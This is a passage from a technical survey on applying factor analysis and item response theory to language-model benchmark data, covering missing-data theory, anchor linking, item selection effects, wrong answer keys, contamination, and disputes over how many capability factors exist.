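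Huang and Gu's application to language models uses metabench, a selection of 858 items from the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, with answers from 5,055 models. They chose three factors and rotated them with varimax. GSM8K's arithmetic problems load most strongly on the first factor, which they call quantitative reasoning. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of everyday situations, dominate the second, procedural commonsense. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dominates the third, misconception resistance. Because each factor lines up with particular benchmarks, we cannot tell from these data whether it reflects a skill or a question format.

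For the five AI models with the highest estimates on each factor, every rank interval includes first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions. Huang and Gu used only AI models with complete responses, so the intervals are this wide even with 858 answers per model and no missing data. The application therefore does not test the missing-data theory. Someone could test it by hiding cells from this full table in the pattern of a real leaderboard and comparing the results.

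### Theory for empty blocks

When a new benchmark appears, evaluators usually run it only on current AI models, which leaves a block of missing scores for older ones. Choi and Yuan (2023), in *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random*, study this pattern for linear factor models with additive noise. Their example is a stock-market experiment that put some companies under new trading rules on a certain date, so nobody could observe how those companies would have fared under the old rules afterward.

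In the simplest case, with one factor and no noise, each score minus its benchmark's mean equals the model's ability times the benchmark's loading. If AI model A has centered scores of 2 on an old benchmark and 3 on a new one, and model B has 4 on the old one, then B would have 6 on the new one. If A had 0 on both, its scores couldn't be used to determine how the benchmarks relate, and B's missing score could be anything.

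Choi and Yuan handle noisy tables with several factors by dividing the empty block into small groups of cells. For each group, they form a smaller table from those cells and the fully observed rows and columns, and complete it with a method that favours few factors. This works because a few missing entries can be recovered, whatever their pattern, if the table around them is large and full. The largest error in the whole table tends to zero as the fully observed part grows.

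Under the theorem, this works only if the fully observed rows and columns carry every factor with comparable strength. If the AI models that took every test differ in mathematics but not in language, their scores cannot show how much a new benchmark depends on language. BenchPress is far from meeting this condition. Of the full blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, the one with 13 benchmarks has only six AI models, so hardly any AI model can have scores on all 133 benchmarks.

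*Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the Rasch model for right-or-wrong answers without assuming that the observed answers are a random sample. It treats the pattern of gaps as given and proves that, in large samples, the estimates are approximately normal and as precise as possible. The gaps still must not depend on the answers.

This flexibility requires denser data. According to Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, applying that theory to uniform sampling with N and J equal requires the share of filled cells to be larger than √(log N/N). They study uniform sampling directly, with N and J of the same order, and need only a constant times log N/N. Ignoring constants, for 1,000 AI models and 1,000 items, the first condition requires about 83 answers per AI model and the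 second about 7.

| Result | Statistical model | Permitted pattern of filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, joint likelihood | Several factors, right or wrong | Same chance for every cell |
| Huang and Gu | Several factors, many score types | Same chance for every cell |
| Peng and colleagues | Rasch | Same chance for every cell |
| Chen and Li | Several factors, mixed score types | Comparable chances for all cells |
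| Choi and Yuan | Several linear factors | Fixed blocks, if the full part carries every factor |
| Chen and colleagues, Rasch inference | Rasch | Many fixed patterns |

None of these results covers several factors, right-or-wrong answers and large empty blocks together, which is the combination that item-level AI data usually present.

### Putting separate blocks on one scale

With some patterns of missing answers, no method can compare all the AI models. Suppose that one group of AI models answered only the items in benchmark 1 and another group only those in benchmark 2, with no AI model or item in common. In the Rasch model, an AI model of ability 1 solves an item of difficulty 0 with probability f(1 − 0) = 0.73, where f is the logistic function. Adding 5 to the second group's abilities and to the difficulties in benchmark 2 leaves every probability unchanged, since f(6 − 5) is also 0.73.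 The same answers would therefore be equally likely whether the second group was far better or far worse than the first.

If lines drawn between each AI model and every item it answered form two or more separate clusters, the models and items have no common scale. Peng and colleagues cannot let the fraction of observed answers fall below (log N)/N because a random pattern with fewer answers usually splits into such clusters.

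With several factors, each separate block can also have its own rotation and stretching, so converting between the scales of two blocks with K factors requires K² + K unknown numbers, or 6 for two factors and 30 for five. These can be estimated from items or AI models that the blocks share, which psychometricians call anchors. A shared item has K loadings and an intercept on each scale, so it gives K + 1 equations, while an AI model evaluated on both blocks gives K. Without noise, K anchor items or K + 1 anchor AI models are enough, as long as they differ from each other in all K directions.

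Testing agencies compare students who sat different versions of an exam by using anchors, which are questions the versions share. Chen and colleagues apply their Rasch theory to two forms of a college admission test linked in this way. They also use senators' votes to place United States senators on a scale from liberal to conservative. Marco Rubio and Judd Gregg never served in the Senate at the same time, but they can be compared through senators whose terms overlapped with both.

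The number of anchor items limits the precision of every comparison between blocks. Suppose 100 AI models in each of two blocks answer one anchor item of medium difficulty in a Rasch model. The item's estimated difficulty then has a standard error of about 0.2 in each block, so the offset between the blocks has a standard error of 0.28. Twenty anchor items reduce this to 0.06, but adding thousands of non-anchor items would not change it. Errors accumulate along a chain of blocks, so five links with standard errors of 0.06 each give a standard error of 0.14 between the two ends.

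AI benchmarks have many items and few AI models, so anchor models link blocks more efficiently than anchor items do. A single AI model that answers 1,000 items of medium difficulty in each block is enough to estimate the offset between two blocks with a standard error of 0.09. Researchers can also run an old AI model unchanged on new tests if someone still has its weights, whereas a student's abilities change over time.

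An anchor item must have the same difficulty in both blocks, and an anchor AI model must have the same ability in both. If the anchor items have leaked into the training data of newer AI models and raised those models' log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5, the link will overestimate the ability of all the newer models by 0.5 logits. An anchor AI model causes a similar error if its developers trained it specifically for one of the two benchmarks. An analyst with only one anchor cannot detect such an error, but one with several can estimate the offset from each separately and look for any that disagree with the rest.

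## Items that are not a random sample of tasks

Benchmark authors pick questions that are hard, easy to grade or already available, so the items in a response matrix are not a random sample of tasks. The consistency theorems can treat the item parameters as fixed numbers, and they require only that every factor affect enough of the items, not that the items be sampled at random. Random sampling matters for the further claim that the recovered factors describe what AI models can do on tasks outside the matrix.

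Suppose an AI model solves 80 percent of algebra tasks and 40 percent of letter-writing tasks. It scores 76 percent on a benchmark with nine algebra items for every letter, but it would succeed 48 percent of the time in an office where four tasks in five are letters and the rest are algebra. A large benchmark with this mix has enough items of both kinds for a researcher to recover both abilities, and anyone who knows the office's mix of tasks can then calculate the 48 percent. If the benchmark contained no letters, the theorems would still hold and the algebra factor would still be accurate, but the matrix would contain no information about letter writing.

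### What condition A4 requires

The requirement on the items is condition A4 of Zhang and colleagues, the lower limit on the smallest singular value of the loading matrix. Put differently, there must be a constant C₁ above zero such that, for every direction u of length 1 in the factor space,

Σ_j (a_j·u)² ≥ C₁²J.

Condition A1 caps the length of each loading vector at a constant C, so a single item can add at most C² to this sum. At least (C₁/C)²J items, a fixed share of the test, must therefore have a nonzero loading in that direction, however sensitive individual items are.

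The inequality must hold in every direction, so having many items that depend on each named factor is not enough. If every item loads equally on reading and maths, the sum is zero in the direction of their difference, and adding more such items cannot separate the two factors.

Random sampling satisfies A4, but so does alternating arithmetic and history questions. A random sample can also miss rare capabilities. If one task in 1,000 needs a capability, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of containing none that need it. A sample of 34,000 would contain about 34. A4 holds in this case because the share stays at 0.1 percent as the test grows, but 34 items may be too few to detect the factor in practice.

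A4 sets no minimum for a single matrix, so a more useful question is how many items a factor must affect before an SVD can detect it.

### A capability that affects 50 items

Random matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, gives an approximate answer. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, added a few simple layers to a large matrix of noise and worked out when an SVD can still find them. For an N × J matrix of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a layer's singular value must exceed

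σ(NJ)^(1/4).

Below this threshold, the largest singular value is the same as it would be for noise alone. The estimated abilities and loadings then contain no information about the true ones.

Suppose that 100 AI models answer 34,000 items, and that 50 of the items depend on skill at solving ciphers, with a loading of 1. Let cipher ability have variance 1 among the AI models. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at its midpoint, so the cipher layer has a singular value of about

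0.25 × √(100 × 50) ≈ 17.7.

An answer with even odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts the threshold at

0.5 × (100 × 34,000)^(1/4) ≈ 21.5.

An SVD of the whole matrix therefore misses the cipher factor. With the 50 cipher items alone, the threshold falls to 0.5 × (100 × 50)^(1/4) ≈ 4.2, and the same layer is four times the threshold.

This calculation is approximate because it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, assumes even odds on every item, ignores all other factors, and applies a result for normal noise to data made up of zeros and ones. With the same simplifications, the theorem also predicts how accurate the estimates are above the threshold. In the table below, agreement is 0 when the estimates are unrelated to the true values and 1 when they are proportional to them.

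| Items that need the skill | Items analysed | Size of the layer | Agreement for abilities | Agreement for loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34,000 | 17.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 34,000 | 25.0 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 34,000 | 30.6 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 34,000 | 55.9 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 50 | 17.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The loadings are so inaccurate in the large matrix because the SVD also gives small random loadings to tens of thousands of items unrelated to the skill.

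A factor with loading a exceeds the threshold only if it affects more than about 4√(J/N)/a² items, where J is the total number of items and N is the number of AI models. With 34,000 items and 100 AI models, a factor with a loading of 1 must affect at least 74 items. Adding 102,000 unrelated items doubles this minimum to 148. With the original 34,000 items and 4,272 AI models, the minimum falls to 12, though it would fall by less if the AI models share mistakes.

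A factor can fail A4 and still be detectable. *How weak are weak factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) distinguishes strong, semi-strong and weak factors. A4 guarantees strong factors, whose singular values grow as fast as √(NJ). A semi-strong factor affects a shrinking share of the items, but its layer still outgrows the noise. A weak factor's layer stays about as large as the noise, so whether an SVD can detect it depends on whether the layer is large enough to exceed the threshold.

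Bykhovskaya and colleagues also construct confidence intervals for a factor's strength that remain valid near the threshold, where the usual normal approximation fails. If such an interval includes the threshold, we can't tell from the data whether the estimated factor contains any information about the true one. Five leading economics journals published about 120 papers that used factor models or related methods between 2015 and 2025, and the vast majority assumed strong factors without testing for them.

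Analysing a small group of items separately works if someone had a reason to group them before looking at the answers. Searching the matrix for items that correlate is riskier, since 34,000 items form 578 million pairs and some will correlate by chance. An analyst can guard against this by using half of the AI models to find the group and the other half to test it.

### Item counts as weights

The number of items per benchmark also affects which abilities the leading factors reflect. Suppose that 5,000 items measure coding, 200 items measure translation, all loadings are 1, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Without noise, the first principal component of the pooled matrix correlates at more than 0.99 with coding ability and at 0.52 with translation ability. The component is almost identical to coding ability, though an analyst might label it general ability. With equal numbers of items,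 it would correlate at 0.87 with both abilities.

The unequal counts change which axis comes first, and therefore what "general" means. They do not contradict the theorems, because the two-dimensional factor space is the same in both cases.

Real collections are just as uneven. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, list the item counts for the second Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Items | Share of all items |
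|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 11,864 | 57.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 5,758 | 27.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 5.7% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long texts) | 712 | 3.4% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 686 | 3.3% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 531 | 2.6% |

The leaderboard's headline score averages the six benchmarks with equal weight, so one IFEval item counts as much as 22 MMLU-Pro items. A factor analysis of the pooled items counts each item once.

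Analysts can correct the imbalance by giving items from small benchmarks more weight in the likelihood. In the coding and translation example, a weight of 25 for each translation item makes the two benchmarks equally influential. The cost is precision, because half of the result now rests on 200 noisy items. If all the items measured a single ability equally well, the weighted estimate would be only as precise as an unweighted one from

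(Σ_j w_j)² / Σ_j w_j² = 10,000² / 130,000 ≈ 769

items, although there are 5,200. Equal weights for the leaderboard's six benchmarks reduce 20,743 items to the equivalent of about 6,160. Error bars need care too. With even odds and loadings of 1, the standard error of an ability in the coding and translation example is 0.07, but a program that treats a weight of 25 as 25 separate answers reports 0.02.

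To balance the benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues draw a small set of items from each one, fit their statistical models, and repeat this 400 times. Sampling also keeps the computation manageable, but small samples miss narrow skills. If 50 of MMLU-Pro's items shared a skill, a random draw of ten items from that benchmark would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including two of them.

Giving each benchmark equal weight is also arbitrary, because a task's weight then depends on how benchmark authors group tasks. In a collection of six benchmarks, publishing the tasks of BIG-Bench Hard as two dozen separate benchmarks would raise their combined weight from a sixth to more than four fifths. Few benchmark collections define the target needed to choose the right weights, such as the tasks in a particular job and how often each occurs.

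### How selection changes the factors

The ways in which items enter and leave benchmarks have different effects on the factors.

| Selection | Distorts loadings? | Hides a factor? | Makes a false factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering against reference AI models | Yes, by concentrating wrong answer keys | Yes, if the reference AI model is good at that skill | Yes, if its relatives are in the matrix |
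| Retiring saturated tests | Little | Yes | Rarely |
| Preferring items that a program can grade | Sometimes, through the answer format | Yes | Sometimes, through the answer format |
| Keeping near-duplicates | Yes | Sometimes, by crowding out small skills | Yes |

#### Filtering against reference AI models

Some authors make a benchmark harder by removing the items that a chosen AI model, the adversary, can solve. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests the effects of this filtering with 18 language models as adversaries. It adapts AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on an adversary's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. The commonsense benchmarks SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande were built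 with AFLite or related algorithms.

Filtering lowered the scores of nearly all the AI models, and stronger adversaries generally lowered them more. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would score 33 percent. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues note that this could be noise, because small changes in score can easily reorder models whose scores are so close together.

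However, noise doesn't explain why AI models built from the same base as the adversary lost the most. These relatives violate local independence, which may be the reason. When local independence holds between two AI models, selecting items that one of them failed doesn't change the other's chance of success on any item. The remaining items are harder on average, but their loadings for the other model stay the same. Suppose instead that a relative has a 50 percent chance of success on every item, and its answers correlate at 0.4 with the adversary's. It then succeeds on 30 percent of the items that the adversary failed, while an unrelated model with the same ability still succeeds on 50 percent. If the matrix also contains unfiltered benchmarks, the whole family appears to have a specific weakness on the filtered one. Removing the adversary and its relatives from the matrix avoids this false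 factor.

Wrong answer keys are a problem for every AI model. If 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and the adversary matches the key on 90 percent of the sound items and 10 percent of the faulty ones, the filter keeps 95 sound items and 45 faulty ones. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5 to 32 percent. Phang and colleagues similarly found that filtering favoured items on which human annotators disagreed, though they note that such disagreement does not always mean the label is wrong.

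Filtering can also hide a factor. If the adversary solves 95 percent of 200 algebra items and half of 200 history items, then 10 algebra items and 100 history items remain. An algebra factor that affected half of the test now affects 9 percent of it.

#### Retirement and automatic grading

AI models had passed the human baselines on the language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE by 2021, according to Phang and colleagues. Such tests are usually retired based on their average scores, so retiring them does little to change the loadings of the remaining items. But it can hide abilities that all the leading models share and smaller ones lack. The remaining items may also be too hard to measure weak models.

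Retiring easy items is a bigger problem for claims about tasks outside the matrix, because many of the things people ask of AI models are easy for all the leading ones. A collection that keeps only items that models still fail is useful for measuring the differences between them, but it is a poor guide to how often they succeed in ordinary use.

Automatic grading favours questions with a short, checkable answer. A program can verify a number more easily than it can judge whether a letter is tactful. If no item requires tact, A4 may hold for every factor in the matrix, but the theorems do not cover the missing one. Grading rules can also add a factor. Hardy and colleagues give the example of an unmodelled tendency to follow the required answer format. An AI model that puts its answers in the wrong place can fail arithmetic, history and logic items, and the resulting correlation looks like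 a general ability.

#### Near-duplicates

When benchmark authors generate many versions of one question, an AI model that misreads one version will probably misread the others. Suppose that m items have a correlation ρ that the real factors do not explain. In one of the noise models that Bykhovskaya and colleagues study, an SVD can detect the group as a factor once

(m − 1)ρ > √(J/N).

With 100 AI models and 34,000 items, 20 exact copies of an item, or 38 versions that correlate at 0.5, are enough to produce a false factor. The cipher skill needed 74 items to be detected. An analysis can therefore show a false factor from duplicates while missing a real skill that has more items.

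If the number of copies stays fixed while the test grows, their share shrinks to zero and they violate A4. If a program instead generates a fixed proportion of variants in every new benchmark, their share does not shrink to zero, so they do not violate A4 in this way, and a larger matrix makes the false factor clearer. Even a single-factor analysis can go wrong, because the factor may shift towards the duplicates and give them high discriminations. Removing repeated wording helps, but items with different wording can also depend on each other.

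### Dependence that remains after fitting factors

Hardy and colleagues looked for such dependence in the answers of 4,287 AI models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. In each round of sampling, they fitted six statistical models to the same items. The simplest had one general factor, and the most complex had a general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors. They then checked, for each pair of items, whether the fit would improve if the statistical model allowed a correlation between the two that its factors do not explain.

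Such correlations remained under all six structures. The tests show that each statistical model is missing something, which could be another capability, an effect of the answer format, or overlap between questions. The tests also assume that the AI models are independent, although Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that many are variants of the same originals. Later parts of their analysis adjust for who submitted each AI model, but these tests do not, so the evidence for dependence between questions is weaker than the number of AI models suggests.

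They also ran a check that shows how easily extra factors can improve a fit. They randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items per benchmark the same, and refitted the statistical models. The comparative fit index is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 for a statistical model that fits no better than one assuming no correlations.

| Statistical model | Index with true benchmarks | Index with shuffled benchmarks |
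|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.760 | not applicable |
| General factor plus six uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.886 | 0.869 |

Adding six uncorrelated benchmark factors raises the fit index by 0.083, but adding factors for six arbitrary groups of items raises it by 0.037. Nearly half of the improvement doesn't depend on which benchmark an item came from, so a better fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures its own capability.

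#### Items grouped by their correct answer

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, traced some of this dependence to a specific cause. They placed 1,348 AI models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard on a two-dimensional map, using the equation

log-odds of a right answer = θ_i + β_j − distance between i and j.

Here θ_i is AI model i's overall ability and β_j is item j's easiness. An AI model does better on nearby items than its ability and the items' easiness alone would predict.

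Items with the same correct answer often clustered together. In a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" and the 105 with the answer "Yes" occupied separate regions. Yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and items with letters as answers scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that an item's ten nearest neighbours within its task always share its answer.

In a task about who is lying, an AI model called BgGPT solved all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model almost certainly gave a single answer to every item, but their average scores, 49 and 51 percent, don't reveal this difference. A tendency to say "Yes" has positive loadings on the items where "Yes" is correct and negative loadings on those where "No" is correct. It can affect all 937 yes-or-no items, which make up 16 percent of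 the matrix. If this share persists in a larger matrix, the tendency satisfies A4, and the theorems guarantee that a researcher will recover it as accurately as a real capability.

The scoring method affects these clusters. Luo and colleagues gave 18 AI models 2,399 items from four benchmarks and, using the same prompt, determined each answer either by the probability of the option's letter or by the probability of its full text. Scoring by letter strengthened the grouping by 0.09 on the same scale, or by 0.06 without the smallest model. A preference for certain letters probably doesn't fully explain this. When they reassigned the letters, the models kept the same option 57 percent of the time and the same letter only 19 percent of the time.

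Adding an effect for each combination of AI model and correct answer changed the rankings considerably. A version of Phi-3 and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761, but leaving the answer effects out of the score in the same fitted statistical model moved Phi-3 from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The typical AI model moved 61 places, or 22 when the answer effects could differ between tasks.

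The adjusted ranking may not be better, because items with the answer "Yes" may require different reasoning from items with the answer "No", so the adjustment can also remove real skill. In the experiment on scoring methods, a similar adjustment for letters lowered the rank correlation with scoring by text from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 AI models. The analysis is more convincing for finding the effect than for correcting scores.

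### Items with a wrong answer key

An item's loading can even have the wrong sign. If the answer key is wrong, better AI models give the key's answer less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They collected answers from 114 AI models, chosen so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers. Their statistical model adds an upper limit u_j to the three-parameter model:

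P(right) = c_j + (u_j − c_j) f(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

On a sound item, the limit u_j should be near 1, because a strong enough AI model almost always matches the answer key. Land and Bikel first estimate the AI models' abilities from items that agree with the overall ranking. They then hold those abilities fixed and fit each item twice, with u_j = 1 and with u_j = 0. They flag the item if the second fit is better, which means that success falls as ability rises.

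Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, of which 81 percent had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of the other items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent had a wrong key. But these figures rely on a language model that combined the judgements of several strong AI models, and the method flags items where strong AI models' answers differ from the key. A mistake that the strong models share would therefore count as an error in the key in both steps. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found clear errors, such as a reference answer that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

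Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others from older data sets. For example, mistakes in GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. These errors make loadings wrong and also create dependence between items.

Automatically deleting every flagged item would be a mistake in a search for several factors. Some items might measure a skill that training for mathematics tends to weaken. If the analysis has only one ability, and it mostly reflects mathematics, success on those items falls as ability rises, just as it does on items with a wrong answer key. It would be better for people to check the flagged items.

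### Contamination

Contamination occurs when an AI model's training data include benchmark items or their answers. It is an interaction between an AI model and an item, because the same item may have leaked to one AI model and not to another. The multidimensional equation then needs an extra term:

log-odds of a right answer = d_j + a_j·θ_i + c_ij,

where c_ij is the advantage that AI model i has on item j from having seen it. Its effect on the factors depends on the pattern of exposure.

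| Pattern of exposure | How it appears in a factor analysis |
|---|---|
| All AI models have seen the item, with equal benefit | An easier item |
| One AI model has seen all the items | Higher ability |
| Some AI models have seen one benchmark | An extra factor for that benchmark |
| Exposure is scattered | Noise, or dependence between particular items |

Suppose 20 of 100 AI models have trained on a benchmark of 1,000 items, and this raises their log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on each item. After subtracting column means, the exposure produces a layer with a singular value of about 0.25 × √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000) ≈ 31.6. This exceeds the threshold of 21.5 for a matrix with 34,000 items, so an SVD can find it. The factor would look like a special skill at whatever the benchmark is meant to measure. Again, A4 doesn't help, because it concerns how many items a factor affects, not why it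 affects them.

A group of AI models that does unusually well on a group of items may also have a real specialisation. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which score other AI models' answers during training, did better on tests of preference than on factual questions, relative to their own average. This is expected given their purpose.

Items with wrong answer keys help separate a model's ability from its prior exposure to the key. Both raise the chance of matching a correct key, but when the key is wrong, ability lowers that chance while exposure still raises it. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. This pattern appeared on preference tests but not on factual questions. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which overlap with the sources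 of these benchmarks.

Land and Bikel consider both accidental contamination and optimisation towards the benchmark plausible. Developers might, for example, repeatedly choose the model version with the best score. They note that the answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Testing on new items written by the same procedure would show whether the advantage extends beyond the published ones, but not what caused it, since an AI model tuned to the benchmark's labelling rules could also do well on the new items.

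## Factors found in real benchmark data and how well they carry over

The first factor analyses of language models, published in 2023, found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three in results from HELM and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). A few months later, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found only one and compared it with g, Spearman's general factor of human intelligence. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

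Newer studies cover more AI models or use finer-grained scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the thesis on BIG-Bench Hard, proposes a "structured capabilities model" that adds each AI model's size to the factor analysis. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied safety benchmarks, which score AI models on whether they refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth.

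| Study | AI models × columns | Scores | Factors, and how the number was chosen | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 tasks | Task averages | 3, Hull method | None, only a second method on the same data |
| Ilić | 1,232 × 22 subtests | Subtest averages | 1, by three rules out of four | A second leaderboard, 88 × 10 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 tests | Test averages | 1 general and 1 narrower, by fit | Two other selections from the same leaderboard |
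| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 × 19 subtasks | Subtask averages | 5, parallel analysis | Subtasks left out of the fit |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 × 8 benchmarks (5,067 items) | Safe or unsafe answers | 3, fit and parallel analysis | AI models left out of the fit |

The Hull method selects the number of factors after which adding more improves the fit very little. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factor of the same rank in random data of the same shape. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 AI models, but only 134 had a valid score on every item. They fitted a separate two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight resulting ability estimates.

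Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyzes individual questions instead. Its matrix covers 100 AI models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks of reasoning and safety, according to Wiggers's announcement. A multidimensional item response model found two stable, dominant dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Because the benchmarks were themselves about reasoning and safety, this result partly reflects which benchmarks were included. A matrix of this shape can also hide narrow skills, like the cipher skill in the previous section. The method may be more useful for checking individual questions. Ai2 gives an example from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, in which a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber. The question tests for age bias, but an AI model also has to keep track of who is who.

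Zhou and colleagues have even more items, 41,871, but they judge benchmarks rather than count factors.

### Where 85 percent and 65.6 percent come from

Later papers quote both 85 percent and 65.6 percent as the share of variance that the general factor explains, sometimes as if both figures came from one study. The first comes from Ilić's 2023 preprint and the second from Ilić and Gignac's 2024 article. Both texts are under the same record on the preprint server, which is probably how the mix-up began.

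The two figures measure different things. Ilić's is the share of total variance in the scores that the first factor explains before rotation, which was 85.4 percent on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 85 percent on GLUE. Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with four specific abilities under a general one, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They then fitted a general factor together with the narrower knowledge-and-reading factor, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. These additions absorb variance that would otherwise count as general. Their figure is the sum of the twelve tests' squared loadings on the general factor, 7.87, divided by 12.

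The average correlation between tests gives a rough idea of how much the method matters. If J tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component explains at least

r + (1 − r)/J

of their variance. Ilić and Gignac's tests correlate at 0.73 on average, so in their data too the first component explains at least 75 percent. For Ilić's leaderboard data, with an average correlation of 0.84, the formula gives 85 percent. About ten points of the difference therefore come from the method and about ten from the data.

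The studies used quite different data. Ilić took every AI model then on the leaderboard and dropped any subtest on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26 percent, roughly the score expected from guessing. Most of what remained was MMLU knowledge questions. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 AI models down to 591 to remove near-copies, and included more mathematics. One of their elementary mathematics question sets correlates at only 0.35 to 0.65 with the other tests.

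Each figure is right for its own data and method. A higher one can simply mean that the tests resemble each other more.

Ilić also split randomly chosen subtests into two groups of ten and found that the general factors of the two groups correlated at 0.99. This is weaker evidence for a single factor than it looks, because two averages of ten tests each will correlate at about 0.98 if the tests correlate at 0.84 on average, whether one factor or several produce those correlations.

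### Does the general factor only track size?

The thesis on BIG-Bench Hard treats the general factor as a proxy for parameter count, and it contains a fairly direct test of that idea. For each subtask, it fits a curve that predicts the score from parameter count alone, then correlates the residuals across subtasks. The average correlation between subtasks falls from 0.64 to 0.48. It would have fallen to about zero if the subtasks were correlated only because of parameter count.

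In the other studies, too, size explains only part of the variance in the general factor. Parameter count correlates with the factor at 0.48 in Ilić's data and 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's, which corresponds to 23 and 29 percent of the variance. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because two AI models of the same size can have trained on very different amounts of text. Such differences in training may account for some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

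Including size in the statistical model doesn't remove its influence from the factors either. In the structured capabilities model, parameter count still predicts 38, 55 and 42 percent of the variation in the three main factors. These factors may also reflect task difficulty. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects and starts to rise in small AI models. The second rises later, and the third, which covers tasks with many steps, is high mainly in the largest models. Difficulty factors would produce the same order. Converting scores to log-odds should remove difficulty factors, but only if the curve and the guessing floors are right.

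### Why studies find one, two or three factors

A factor can appear only if some tasks measure it and the AI models differ on it. Four of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks measured language modelling directly. The leaderboard Ilić used had no such task, so a language modelling factor could not have appeared there even if it is real.

The choice of AI models matters just as much, especially in a sample of only 29. In Burnell and colleagues' results, two closely related OpenAI systems, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, and the next highest is 1.04. Those two systems account for 78 percent of the variance in reasoning scores. A single small system, text-ada-001, scores −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for 56 percent of the variance in language modelling scores. A different sample of 29 could easily have given different factors. The three-factor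 statistical model also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit.

The size of the general factor also depends on how widely the AI models vary in ability. Suppose an AI model's log-odds on a benchmark are the sum of its general ability and a specialised skill, and that the specialised skill has a standard deviation of 1. In a collection that runs from tiny AI models to the best ones, general ability might have a standard deviation of 3, and it would then explain 90 percent of the variance. If we kept the same benchmark but included only the best of those AI models, the standard deviation of general ability might be 0.3, and general ability would explain 8 percent.

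Some of the disagreement is about presentation, because "three factors" and "one general factor" can describe the same data. Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors. Comprehension correlates with language modelling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51, and language modelling correlates with reasoning at 0.22. If one general factor causes these correlations, each correlation is the product of two loadings on that factor. The loadings are then 1.00 for comprehension, 0.43 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning. Comprehension would be the general factor, with two narrower factors beside it, which is fairly close to what Ilić and Gignac report. With 29 AI models, the correlations are very uncertain, so the exact loadings mean little.

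#### Different rules, different numbers

The answer depends on the rule even when the data are the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied several rules to their safety data, some to the eight abilities and others to the individual items.

| Rule | Data | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | Items | 2 |
| Parallel analysis with principal components | Eight abilities | 2 |
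| Parallel analysis with common factors | Eight abilities | 3 |
| Comparative fit index of at least 0.95 | Eight abilities | 3 |
| Akaike information criterion (AIC), 1 to 4 tried | Items | 4 |
| Prediction of held-out AI models, 1 to 4 tried | Items | 4 |
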